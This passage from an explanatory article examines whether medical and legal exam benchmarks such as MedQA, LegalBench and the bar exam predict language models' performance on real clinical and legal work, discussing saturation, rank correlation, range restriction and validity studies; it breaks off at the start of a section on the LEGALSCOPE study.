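# Do Exam and Reasoning Benchmarks Predict How AI Performs in Legal and Medical Work?

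## Exam benchmarks, professional work and what it means to predict

Large language models are computer programs trained on very large collections of writing to generate text. Lawyers use them to summarise cases and draft documents. Clinicians use them to write up visits, read patient records and reply to messages. Members of the public ask them for legal and medical advice. Developers often introduce a new model to these professions by quoting its scores on benchmarks. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as a fixed dataset of tasks and a scoring procedure.

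An exam benchmark is a set of questions with known answers, usually taken from a professional exam or modelled on one. A reasoning benchmark tests general problem solving (mathematics, logic, coding) and isn't tied to a profession. Both differ from a deployment task, which is the work people actually use the system for, with its real inputs, users and consequences. Whether benchmark scores predict performance on deployment tasks is an empirical question, but an imprecise one, because "predict" can mean several things.

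### A question and a piece of work

Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, built the MedQA benchmark from medical licensing exam questions. One sample question describes a 27-year-old man who has had pain on urination for three days. He uses condoms with his girlfriend but had unprotected sex once on a trip to Cancun. He has type 1 diabetes, and his mother has rheumatoid arthritis. His urine contains white blood cells but no blood, and a culture is negative. The candidate picks the most likely cause from *Chlamydia trachomatis*, lupus, tuberculosis and the syphilis bacterium. The answer is chlamydia, which does not grow in a routine urine culture. Some details are meant to mislead, such as the mother's arthritis, which weakly suggests lupus. The question includes every fact the candidate needs, and exactly one option is right.

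Multiple-choice questions on American bar exams are built the same way. In an invented example, a landowner agrees orally to sell a field. The buyer pays part of the price, moves in and puts up a barn, but the landowner then refuses to sign the deed. The candidate must decide whether the buyer can force the sale. Two options are "yes" and two are "no", each with a reason. The correct answer is "yes, because the buyer's part performance makes up for the missing written contract".

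Suppose a lawyer asks a model to summarise an eighty-page judgment in two pages. The judgment may contain a majority opinion, a concurrence and a dissent, and the sentence that binds later courts may be in the middle of a paragraph about something else. The model has to separate the ruling from the judge's passing remarks and keep the facts the ruling depended on. It has to cut most of the rest, and what it can cut depends on whether the reader is a litigator with a similar case or the party who lost. Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *LEXAM*, list summarisation among the legal uses of language models that researchers have studied. They also explain that software that counts shared words grades legal writing badly, because an answer can be sound with little of the reference answer's wording or unsound with much of it.

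In medicine, models are commonly used to draft visit notes. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, publishes a sample transcript with *MedScribe*, its test of note drafting. A school-age patient has had a sore throat for four days, and the patient's grandmother fears mononucleosis because a brother had it. Over a rambling conversation, it emerges that the patient stopped taking omeprazole in September and takes Benadryl every morning instead of the Zyrtec on the medication list. The list also contains both sertraline and escitalopram, two antidepressants of the same class. The patient has gained 23 pounds in two months and has a pulse of 142, which the doctor attributes to the illness. The tests come back negative, and the doctor diagnoses a cold.

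The model has to turn this into a SOAP note, the standard format with subjective, objective, assessment and plan sections, with no answer options to choose from. A note that left out the weight gain would read well but would be a bad note. This is also a tidy case, because Vals AI had software generate the transcripts from real, de-identified notes. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) points out that actual health records contain ambiguities, inconsistencies and local shorthand. An automatic scribe also has to deal with speech-recognition errors because it works from audio, as Latif, Faisal and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Robustness of LLM-Based Ambient Scribes for SOAP Note Generation*.

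### The main benchmarks

Six sets of questions come up again and again:

- MedQA has 12,723 questions in English, drawn from real and mock US licensing exams, each with four options. Jin and colleagues set aside 1,273 of them for testing.
- MedMCQA has more than 194,000 four-option questions from Indian medical entrance exams, by the count in *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022), a Google paper.
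- Medical MMLU is a slice of a general multiple-choice test. *MedMASLab* (2026) gives its six subjects as anatomy, clinical knowledge, professional medicine, medical genetics, college medicine and college biology. The items can be pure recall: one sample is about what a "dished face" profile often goes with.
- LegalBench is a crowd-sourced collection of legal reasoning tasks in six categories, which Vals AI's *LegalBench* lists as issue-spotting, rule-recall, rule-conclusion, rule-application, interpretation and rhetorical understanding. Most of it did not come from an exam, but it has fixed questions and known answers, so it belongs with the exam benchmarks.
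- LEXam has 7,537 questions from 340 law exams at the University of Zurich, in English and German. Of these, 2,841 require a written answer.
- The Uniform Bar Exam is the licensing exam of many US states. Half the marks come from 200 multiple-choice questions, and half from six essays and two practical writing tasks.

Unlike the other exams, the bar exam already includes a part that resembles work, and its successor goes further. *NextGen UBE Sample Questions*, from the National Conference of Bar Examiners, describes an exam with a July 2026 launch date that gives about a third of its time to performance tasks. In these, candidates get a client's file and a small library of legal sources and must produce work that a beginning lawyer could produce. Standalone multiple-choice questions take up about 40% of the time.

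Reasoning benchmarks contain no law or medicine. Fan and colleagues mention Olympiad mathematics and physics problems, where a program can check the final number or the proof. By publishing these results next to exam scores, developers imply that general problem-solving ability carries over to professional tasks.

### Saturation

When Jin and colleagues released MedQA in 2020, the best method they tried got 36.7% of the English questions right, against 25% for guessing. On Vals AI's April 2026 *MedQA* leaderboard, OpenAI's o1 ranked first with 96.52%, and the tenth-ranked model scored 95.88%. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models.

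MedQA is saturated, meaning that the leading models all score near the ceiling and the test no longer separates them. Vals AI drew 2,000 questions from MedQA. At 96% accuracy, a sample of that size has a margin of error of just under one percentage point either way, which is wider than the spread of the top ten, so their order may be mostly luck. That would explain why o1, a 2024 model, ranked above much newer ones. On LegalBench, o1 ranked 87th in October 2026.

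Models with nearly the same MedQA score can still differ widely on MedScribe. Nine of MedQA's top ten models also appear in the MedScribe results. Their MedQA scores differ by at most half a point, but their MedScribe scores range from 69% to 88%. MedQA scores still vary among weaker models (GPT 3.5 got 58%), so a hospital could use the test to tell an old model from a new one, but not to choose between two current ones.

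The results for LegalBench are less clear. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5 led with 88.56%, and the top ten models were within 1.6 points of each other. These scores are well below 100%, and some of the missing marks may be due to the answer key. One question is about where the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure describe notice requirements. The keyed answer is Rule 4, which covers notice that a lawsuit has begun, and a model that answered Rule 5, which covers serving later papers, was marked wrong. Vals AI itself calls the question tricky, because both rules deal with notice and the question doesn't specify which kind, so a better lawyer would not necessarily score higher on it.

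The top LEXam scores that Fan and colleagues report leave room for improvement. GPT-5.2 led on multiple-choice questions with sixteen options, scoring 52.5%, where guessing yields about 6%. GPT-5 led on the written answers, which a panel of language models graded, with 70.2 out of 100. Several generations of models have appeared since.

### Level, rank and threshold

People who ask whether exam scores predict professional performance may be asking any of three questions, and the answers can differ for the same set of models.

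One is about the level gap: does a model score lower on real work than on the exam, and by how much? Another is about rank correlation: does the exam put models in the same order as the work does? The usual measure is Spearman's rho,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's place on the exam and its place on the work. It runs from 1 (same order) to −1 (opposite order). The remaining question is about a threshold: does a given exam score show that a model is good enough for a particular use?

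An example with invented numbers shows this independence. A hospital tests four models on drafting notes, and a law firm tests four others on summarising judgments. Both also have their own models' exam scores.

| Model | Hospital: exam | Hospital: work | Law firm: exam | Law firm: work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 60 | 82 | 79 |
| B | 90 | 50 | 81 | 80 |
| C | 85 | 40 | 80 | 81 |
| D | 80 | 30 | 79 | 82 |

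At the hospital, the average level gap between exam and note-drafting scores is 42.5 points. The models rank in the same order on both, so every *d* is zero and rho is 1. The exam score is therefore a very poor estimate of how well a model drafts notes, but picking the model with the highest exam score would still select the best one.

At the law firm the average exam score and the average work score are both 80.5, so on average there is no gap at all. But the order is exactly reversed. The squared differences add up to 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20, and rho is 1 − 120/60 = −1. The firm that buys the top exam scorer gets the worst summariser. (It loses only three points by this. A terrible rank correlation among near-equals can be cheap.)

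Suppose both buyers require a score of at least 70 on the work. No model qualifies at the hospital, even though the exam ranks the models there in the same order as the work does, while all four qualify at the law firm, where the exam reverses the order. At the hospital, the work score happens to equal twice the exam score minus 130, so a model would need a perfect exam score to reach 70. But the hospital can know that only because it has already measured the work.

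A threshold also depends on which errors matter. McKinney and colleagues give the example of a condition that appears in 5% of notes. A model that always answers "negative" is 95% accurate but misses every patient who has the condition.

Models with nearly equal exam scores can perform very differently on clinical work. GPT 5.1 scored 96.38% on MedQA and 88.09% on MedScribe, a gap of 8 points, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 95.81% and 69.92%, a gap of 26. *Measuring Healthcare AI Where It Actually Works* (Krishnan, 2026) reports on a further task, MedCode, in which models assign diagnosis codes for billing. Gemini 3 Flash ranked first on MedCode with 55.92%, despite ranking near the bottom on MedScribe. Model rankings can therefore differ from one clinical paperwork task to another, and a single exam ranking cannot match them all.

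These comparisons need care for two reasons. First, MedScribe uses a model as its grader, which agreed with the majority of human graders on 80.5% of 180 checks. Second, percentages from different tests are not directly comparable. Fan and colleagues gave seven models the same legal statements with a varying number of answer options. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 69% right with four options and 36% with thirty-two, although its legal knowledge was the same. Part of any gap between a model's scores on an exam and on a deployment task may therefore come from the exam's format, which is one reason to compare how models rank as well as how they score.

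### Exam scores in public claims

*GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022) reported that GPT-3.5 fell short of a pass on the multiple-choice part of the bar exam but did far better than chance. Three months later OpenAI launched GPT-4, and the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave its score on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam as 298 out of 400, around the 90th percentile of test-takers. GPT-3.5 scored 213, around the 10th percentile. The legal press repeated the percentile for GPT-4, as in ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*.

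*GPT-4 to GPT-3.5* (2023) compared the two models on an exam for trainee plastic surgeons. GPT-3.5 scored 51%, which put it at the 3rd percentile of residents, and GPT-4 scored 78%, which put it at the 97th. A percentile also depends on the other candidates' scores, and most residents scored between the two models, so a gain of 27 points became a gain of 94 percentiles.

OpenAI gave no source for the percentile in its bar exam claim, and the examiners publish no percentiles for the Uniform Bar Exam. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, traced the figure to a likely source, a chart from the February 2019 exam in Illinois, where a score of 300 falls at the 90th percentile. Most people who sit the bar in February are retaking it after failing in July, and they score lower. On a July chart, GPT-4's score falls at about the 68th percentile.

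Martínez then estimated how GPT-4 would compare with first-time test takers. The estimate assumes a bell curve with a mean of 287.6, twice the published first-timer average on the multiple-choice half, and a spread inferred from New York's pass rate. This puts GPT-4 at the 62nd percentile. To compare it with people who passed, Martínez excluded everyone below 270, the most common pass mark. That removes the bottom 31%, so GPT-4 is ahead of (62 − 31)/(100 − 31), or about 45%, of the rest. (The paper's abstract gives 48%, the figure in its tables for a score of 300.) These figures are also estimates, and they depend on the assumed curve. They don't cast doubt on GPT-4's pass, but they suggest it did about as well on this exam as an average new lawyer, rather than placing in the "top 10%".

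Martínez also re-ran the multiple-choice half, and GPT-4 got 75.6% correct, against 75.7% originally. The score depended on how the instructions were worded, rising from 70.9% with a bare request to 79.5% with worked examples. The written score was less reliable because the original graders were lawyers without bar examiners' training or an official rubric. They compared GPT-4's answers with "representative good answers" from Maryland, whose own marks are unknown.

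*Caveat Lector* (2024) argues that a single pass reveals little about how a model would handle real legal problems, though it grants that GPT-4 had to draft memos on complicated facts and that this was impressive. But GPT-4 did worst on the written half of the exam, which is the part most like a lawyer's work, and its score there was also the least certain. If that score is taken at face value, Martínez places GPT-4 at the 15th percentile of those who passed, compared with the 69th on multiple choice.

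## Why an exam score might predict practice for people but not for models

Medical licensing and bar exams were written for people, and researchers have compared people's scores with their later work. The scores partly predict that work, more clearly for doctors than for lawyers. Whether a language model's scores also predict its work depends on why people's scores do.

### Doctors' scores and their patients

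Doctors in the United States must pass the three-step United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), the exam MedQA is based on. *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* (Abulela, Jurich and colleagues, 2025) matched doctors' scores to hospital deaths in Pennsylvania from 2017 to 2019. It covered 150,907 patients with heart attacks, heart failure, pneumonia, stroke or chronic lung disease, treated by 1,744 doctors in 170 hospitals. About 2.7% of the patients died.

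Patients whose doctor scored one standard deviation above average on the exam (roughly the 84th percentile) had 6% lower odds of dying (95% confidence interval 1% to 11%), after adjusting for the patient's age and illnesses and for features of the doctor and the hospital. At the average death rate, that is between one and two fewer deaths per thousand patients. Norcini and colleagues had earlier estimated a 5.51% reduction from the same hospital records, so the 6% result is a re-analysis and not a replication.

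*Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) examined a different exam, which certifies specialists in internal medicine after their hospital training. The study covered 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors and 455,120 hospital stays. Seven-day mortality was 8.0% lower for patients of doctors who scored in the top quarter than for patients of those in the bottom quarter, or about three fewer deaths per thousand. For thirty-day mortality, the difference was 3.5%.

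Gray and colleagues also looked at the ratings that supervisors gave these doctors at the end of training, and these predicted none of the outcomes. The written exam therefore predicted patients' survival better than the judgement of people who had watched the doctors work. This suggests that expert ratings don't always measure a doctor's ability better than exams do.

All of this evidence is observational, and much of it comes from the examiners. Abulela and colleagues did their study within the National Board of Medical Examiners, and the certifying board took part in Gray and colleagues' study, according to ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024). The Sheriff of Sodium's *Journal Club* (2024), a commentary on medical education, objects to the Norcini analysis at length and points out who employed the researchers. High scorers may also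 get jobs in better hospitals, although Gray and colleagues dealt with that by comparing doctors within the same hospital. *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* adds evidence from another country and on another outcome, linking low marks in two postgraduate exams to later disciplinary sanctions.

The effects are small partly because one doctor has limited influence on whether a patient dies. Abulela and colleagues attribute about 5% of the variation in mortality to differences between doctors and 12% to differences between hospitals. *Decoupling the United States Medical Licensing Examinations (USMLEs) From the Medical Curriculum* makes a similar point about teamwork, and notes mixed evidence on how well the scores predict performance during residency. The exam also leaves out things that matter. In the Pennsylvania data, patients of doctors trained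 abroad had 17% lower odds of dying than patients of US graduates with the same scores. A difference that large would require a gap of about three standard deviations in exam score.

### Lawyers' scores and their ratings

The main evidence on lawyers is a Nevada study that compared the first-attempt bar exam scores of 524 recently admitted lawyers with ratings of 26 skills by supervisors, peers and judges. When a lawyer's score was one standard deviation higher, supervisors' ratings were 2% higher, judges' ratings were 4% higher and peers' ratings were no different. The state bar's magazine, Nevada Lawyer (2023), reports that the multiple-choice score had a "negligible, although positive" relationship with the ratings.

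"Negligible" may be a little too strong. The percentages are shares of a five-point scale, but nearly all the ratings fell between three and five, so the judges' 4% is a tenth of the range they used. The total exam score explained at most 12% of the variation in any group's ratings, a correlation of at most about 0.35. But the lawyers chose their own raters, and only 37% of those invited took part. About half of the 84 lawyers who had failed the exam on their first attempt later received average or better ratings.

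The multiple-choice half of the exam explained up to 10% of the variation in ratings, while the practical writing tasks explained no more than 3%, even though they look most like a lawyer's work. This may be because the exam has only two of these practical tasks, compared with 200 multiple-choice questions, and a score based on two tasks depends a lot on luck. A more realistic test can therefore be a worse predictor if it is also shorter.

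### People who fail don't practise

People who never pass a licensing exam can't practice, so nobody can measure their work. Researchers can only compare people who passed, and because those people's scores are similar, the correlation between scores and performance is weaker. This effect is called range restriction, and Abulela and colleagues say it probably makes their own result too small.

The size of the effect follows from a simple model. Suppose that among all candidates, exam score and quality of work have a correlation of *r*, with both measured in standard deviations. The quality of work is then *r* times the score, plus other influences with a variance of 1 − *r*². Now remove the people who fail, so that the spread of scores shrinks to a fraction *u* of what it was. The slope and the other influences stay the same, but the variance in quality that comes from the scores falls from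 *r*² to *r*²*u*². The correlation among those who remain is

$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

The bar exam gives an example. On the bell curve that Martínez assumed for first-time takers, a pass mark of 270 removes the bottom 31%, which cuts the spread of scores to about 70% of its original size. If the correlation among all candidates were 0.5, the correlation among those who passed would be

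$$r' = \frac{0.5 \times 0.7}{\sqrt{1 - 0.25 + 0.25 \times 0.49}} \approx 0.37$$

An exam could thus be a fairly good guide to who should practise even if it predicts performance only modestly among people who do. The formula assumes a straight-line relationship with the same scatter at every score. If the correlation among those who passed is zero, as it roughly was for the Nevada peer ratings, the corrected correlation is also zero.

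### What comes with a person's score

A licensing exam can leave out most of what a doctor or lawyer needs because the people who take it have much else in common. A new doctor has spent years in lectures and on wards, has had supervisors correct mistakes, and knows without being tested on it that a patient who can't swallow can't take a tablet. Someone who knows enough to pass has usually learned the rest during training. Licensing bodies also don't rely on the exam alone. *Nevada's New Bar Exam Trades Rote Memorization for Real-World Lawyering* (Weatherford, 2025) reports that, after the bar exam study, Nevada's supreme court approved a new licensing process that includes supervised work with clients.

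A language model can acquire the knowledge an exam tests without the practical skills the work requires. It has read textbooks, and perhaps the exam questions themselves, but has never had to find out which of a patient's twelve listed medications the patient really takes. A high score shows that the model has the knowledge the exam samples. Inferring practical skills from that knowledge relies on the fact that people who have one usually have the other.

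Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) state this argument formally in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. People misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions are enough to expose the mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a set a keystone. A person who answers every keystone question correctly must understand the concept. If models can misunderstand it in ways that people don't, a model may answer every keystone question correctly and still misunderstand the concept.

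To test this, they asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example of it and 40% of the time when asked to edit one. They also misjudged whether an example fitted the concept on roughly 27% of questions, where guessing would be wrong on 50%.

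These results are limited evidence about professional exams. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and none of the concepts is legal or medical. Mancoridis and colleagues also assume that a person who can define a concept can use it, but many law students can recite the test for negligence and still misapply it. And a good bar exam question already tests whether people can apply a concept, not just define it.

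There is also some evidence that models and people find different things difficult. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, gave ten models and eleven people a game of finding tokens hidden in boxes. People struggled to remember which boxes they had opened, while the models were given the full history and often failed to act on it. Across the tests, the versions that were hard for people were no harder for eight of the ten models, and sometimes easier. For GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the pattern of difficulty matched people's about as well as people's patterns match each other. These two were among the strongest models tested, so the mismatch may be shrinking.

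### The general factor

The best counterargument is that different abilities seem to go together in models too. A model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on others, even on unrelated subjects. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in a set of 17, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

Psychologists found the same pattern in people more than a century ago and summarised it with a general factor, a single underlying score that accounts for much of the variation on every test. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) reports that this factor usually explains 40–60% of the variation in people. The share seems to be larger for models. When Haznitrama and colleagues analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks, one factor explained 75% of the variation. Krakauer notes that the general factor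 strongly predicts people's job performance across occupations. If the same is true of models, an exam score could predict casework even though the model has never worked on a ward, because both draw on general ability.

How well an exam score predicts performance on a piece of work depends on how strongly each correlates with the general factor, a correlation called its loading. If the exam and the work have nothing in common except the general factor, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings. An average benchmark in the analysis by Haznitrama and colleagues has a loading of about 0.87. If drafting visit notes had a loading of 0.8, an exam with that average loading would correlate with it at 0.70. If drafting notes had a loading of 0.3, the correlation would be 0.26. Someone has to grade the notes to find the actual loading, because benchmark data alone can't supply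 it.

The factor may also look stronger than it is, because most of these datasets mix old models with new ones. Epoch AI warns that models separated by years differ on almost any task. Krakauer found that one factor explained 90% of the variation on five benchmarks among 19 models, but 64% on four benchmarks among the four models released since September 2024. Four models are too few to establish a decline. Still, a hospital or law firm chooses among current models, whose general ability differs much less, so the range restriction formula applies to them as it does to lawyers who have passed the bar.

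A single general factor doesn't fully explain models' scores. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures for the scores of more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard. The structure that best predicted held-out answers had a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark, so part of each score reflects something specific to that test. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a second, borderline dimension that separates models good at multi-step tasks with tools from models good at vision and mathematics. A buyer who wants a model to work through a case file might care about that difference, and an exam score may not reveal it.

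The general factor argument therefore makes it plausible that exams rank very different models in roughly the right order. A buyer can't use it to estimate the level gap or to judge whether the best model is good enough.

### Construct and predictive validity

Psychologists distinguish a test's construct validity, which is how well it measures the ability it is said to measure, from its predictive validity, which is how well its scores forecast a separately measured result. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* that medical benchmarks need evidence of both, and that hospitals can supply it from patient records.

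A test can predict an outcome without being a good measure of what it is meant to test. Alaa and colleagues give the example of a depression questionnaire that focuses on sleep and appetite and neglects low mood. It might predict later episodes of depression well enough but would measure depression poorly. Such a test is fragile. Among night-shift workers, for example, poor sleep is a weaker sign of depression because their schedule can also cause it. Licensing exams could be similarly fragile when models take them. Alaa and colleagues adopt the modern view that validity belongs to an interpretation of a score, not to the test itself. On this view, the same exam can support a conclusion about a person but fail to support it about a model.

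They tested the idea on MedQA, where the correct answer is often a drug or a diagnosis. For each question, they searched the records of a large academic hospital for ten notes in which a doctor had settled on the same one. They then compared each model's accuracy on the questions with its accuracy on the matched patients. The last column below gives accuracy on patients whose matching exam question the model had answered correctly.

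| Model | MedQA | Real patients | Real patients, if exam question was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% |

Average accuracy falls from 61% on the MedQA exam to 36% on real patient records. Alaa and colleagues suspect that the exam's answer options explain much of the drop, since real records don't come with any, and accuracy on MedQA fell when they added more. They also found that real notes mention far more medical concepts than exam questions do, and that MedQA focuses more on diagnosis than on treatment.

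The models' ranking on MedQA doesn't carry over to the real notes either. Alaa and colleagues write of a "modest correlation", but the rank correlation calculated from these figures is about zero. (They also write that GPT-4 tops MedQA, though PMY MedLlama is first in their own table.) But with only seven models, a result near zero could easily occur by chance even if the true correlation were 0.3 or 0.4. GPT-4 also gave no answer on many of the real notes, which lowered its score for a reason that may have little to do with medical knowledge.

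The last column is the most direct test of predictive validity. Most models were more likely to get patients right when they had answered the matching exam question correctly, though they were still wrong about half the time or more. The gain was 14 points for Orpomed, 13 for Biomerge and one for GPT-4. Alaa and colleagues conclude that a correct answer adds little to the odds of getting the matching patients right, which is true of GPT-4 but not of Orpomed or Biomerge.

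The models are old, the records come from one hospital, and two patients who need the same drug may have little else in common. Alaa and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept. They propose that hospitals test public benchmarks against their own records and publish only the validity scores. This would protect patients' privacy and show which benchmarks deserve attention.

### When a score settles a decision

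A hospital has to decide about a single model, but a correlation describes a whole group of models. Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, give a condition for when a benchmark result is enough to make such a decision. A benchmark is complete for a decision if any two systems with the same result also call for the same decision. There is then a rule that gives the right decision for every system from its result alone. No such rule exists if even two systems have the same result but call for different decisions. Mansouri and Arai call such a pair benchmark twins.

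Suppose models X and Y both score 90% on MedQA. A hospital wants to let a model file visit notes without a line-by-line check, provided that no more than 2% of the notes leave out something serious. X leaves out something serious in 1% of its notes and Y in 6%, so the hospital should accept X and reject Y. It can't tell them apart from the exam score, or from anything calculated from that score alone, such as a percentile or margin of error, because these are the same for both models. It would help to have clinicians check 200 notes from each model, since they could expect to find about two serious omissions from X and twelve from Y.

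The same score may be enough for a different decision. If the hospital only wants to decide which models to try on its own notes, and it would try any model that scores above 85%, then X and Y both qualify. People with equal exam scores can also differ in how well they practice. Licensing boards deal with this by also requiring a degree and, in medicine, supervised training.

Mansouri and Arai tested their idea on toxicology, materials and image data, not on language models, and the toxicology result shows how strict the condition is. They asked whether seven laboratory tests on a chemical determine the result of an eighth. By their measure, 97.9% of cases were ambiguous, because chemicals with identical results on the seven tests could differ on the eighth. Yet predicting the majority result within each group of identical chemicals was wrong for only 1.19% of chemicals. This error rate is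 low partly because the eighth test is rarely positive. Using the seven results removed only about 15% of the errors made by always predicting the more common result. Mansouri and Arai therefore also offer a version that weights each wrong decision by how serious it is. This suits a hospital better, since missing a drug allergy in a note is more serious than misspelling a street name.

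## Correlations between exam scores and casework across many models

Models that do well on one kind of task tend to do well on others, so exam scores should partly predict casework. Measuring how well they do so requires both exam scores and graded casework for each of many models. Several groups published such comparisons in 2025 and 2026. The correlations are substantial when the models range from weak to strong, but much smaller among the strongest models.

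### Clinical results pooled from 168 studies

Kim and Yoon (2025), in *Questioning Our Questions*, pooled results from existing studies of language models on clinical tasks. They found 19,322 papers published between January 2023 and January 2025 and kept 168. To be included, a paper had to test at least three models. The 168 papers contain 702 results, for 85 models on 195 tasks.

For each task, Kim and Yoon compared the models' order on the task with their order on a benchmark. They then averaged the rank correlations, giving somewhat more weight to tasks with more test cases. MedQA came out as the best predictor, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.59. Its average correlation with other medical benchmarks is 0.81, so it predicts other exams better than it predicts clinical results. How well it predicts depends heavily on the kind of task:

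| Clinical task | Rank correlation with MedQA | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending treatment | 0.80 | 5 |
| Clinical knowledge | 0.70 | 25 |
| Diagnosis | 0.70 | 26 |
| Answering patients | 0.52 | 7 |
| Overall management | 0.48 | 14 |
| Extracting information from text | 0.28 | 13 |

MedQA scores best predict performance on tasks that resemble exam questions. By source of material, the correlation is 0.76 for questions from specialist board exams, 0.66 for quizzes, 0.58 for questions that patients often ask and 0.54 for case descriptions. Information extraction has the lowest correlation of the task types, possibly because the answer is already in the report or notes the model is given, so the model has to read closely rather than recall medicine.

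Some rows rest on very little data. The treatment row covers five tasks, and a typical task has only three or four models. With three models, Spearman's rho can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, and a random ranking has a one in six chance of matching the benchmark perfectly. The lead of treatment over diagnosis could easily be due to chance. The gap between diagnosis and information extraction is less likely to be due to chance, since both rows cover more tasks.

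Kim and Yoon also estimated each model's overall clinical performance, adjusting for the type of task and how researchers graded it. On that estimate, GPT-4 and GPT-4o often did better than the doctors' average, so a weak correlation with exam scores doesn't mean the models did the work badly.

### A school mathematics test predicts nearly as well

Kim and Yoon ran the same comparison with non-medical benchmarks, including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, and HumanEval, in which models write short computer programs. Many benchmark scores were missing, so they estimated them, and they also repeated the analysis with published scores only.

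| Benchmark | Subject | Rank correlation with clinical results | Published scores only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | US medical licensing | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| MMLU clinical knowledge | Medicine | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| MedMCQA | Indian medical entrance exams | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| MATH | Harder mathematics | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| PubMedQA | Reading medical abstracts | 0.39 | 0.38 |
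| MMLU anatomy | Medicine | 0.30 | 0.54 |

GSM8K scores correlate with casework as strongly as MedMCQA scores do, and much more strongly than PubMedQA scores do. MedQA's correlation is only 0.05 higher than GSM8K's, and Kim and Yoon give no margin of error for that difference.

Word problems don't measure clinical skill, so GSM8K probably predicts clinical results through the general factor. Much of MedQA's predictive power may come from the same factor. MedQA's average correlation with general benchmarks is 0.87, slightly higher than with medical ones, though two outliers, PubMedQA and anatomy, pull the medical average down. The 0.59 correlation therefore shows that MedQA has some predictive validity, but it is weak evidence of construct validity. A hospital that knows one model is far better than another at mathematics and programming can already guess which will do better on clinical tasks,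 and MedQA scores would probably improve that guess only a little.

The 0.59 correlation also allows a rough estimate of clinical work's loading on the general factor. If MedQA has the average benchmark's loading of 0.87 and shares only the general factor with clinical work, the clinical tasks would have an average loading of 0.59/0.87, or about 0.68. The same calculation gives 0.32 for information extraction.

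### How solid the 0.59 is

Of the 702 "clinical" results, 463 (66%) came from multiple-choice questions, and 39% came from board exams or quizzes. Kim and Yoon were therefore partly comparing one exam with another, which should raise the correlation. The effect seems small, because the correlation was 0.60 on multiple-choice tasks and 0.55 where clinicians rated the answers. But the clinicians' ratings cover only 25 tasks, and answering a written case well is not the same as working well on a ward.

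The small number of models per task, 3.6 on average, pushes the other way. In small samples, Spearman's rho comes out too low on average. If two tests have a true rank correlation of ρ, and scores on both follow bell curves with an underlying Pearson correlation *r*, the average rho in samples of *n* models is

$$\frac{6}{\pi(n+1)}\left[\arcsin r + (n-2)\arcsin\frac{r}{2}\right], \qquad r = 2\sin\frac{\pi\rho}{6}$$

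For a true correlation of 0.81, this gives about 0.66 with three models and 0.69 with four. Kim and Yoon calculated the correlations between benchmarks from dozens of models at a time, so this problem barely affects their figures. Small samples could therefore explain roughly half of the gap between 0.81 and 0.59. Noise in the clinical results, some of which come from as few as 20 test cases, would explain a little more.

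Over 40% of all benchmark scores were missing, so Kim and Yoon estimated them from the same model's scores on related benchmarks. They found published MedQA scores for 129 of 138 models, and MedQA's correlation hardly changes when they leave out the estimates. But they had only 61 published scores for anatomy, and its correlation rises from 0.30 to 0.54 without the estimates, so the order of the lesser benchmarks in the table is unreliable.

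Many of the original papers identified their model only as "ChatGPT" or something similar. For journal papers that did this, Kim and Yoon assumed the model was the newest version available three months before the journal received the manuscript. They probably matched some clinical results with the wrong version's exam score, which would usually weaken the correlation.

The age of the models is a more serious limit. More than half of the results are for GPT models, and the collection doesn't include reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Many of the comparisons are probably between GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a weaker model, which almost any benchmark would rank correctly. The 0.59 correlation therefore doesn't help in choosing among models that score near MedQA's ceiling.

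### Law exams and Chinese court cases

*LEGALSCOPE* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoided several of these problems by giving the same 28 models both an exam and casework. It counts different settings of one model, such as GPT-5.5 at medium and high effort, as separate models. The exam has 861 questions: 603 from the United States, 94 from China, 86 from the United Kingdom and 78 from Australia.

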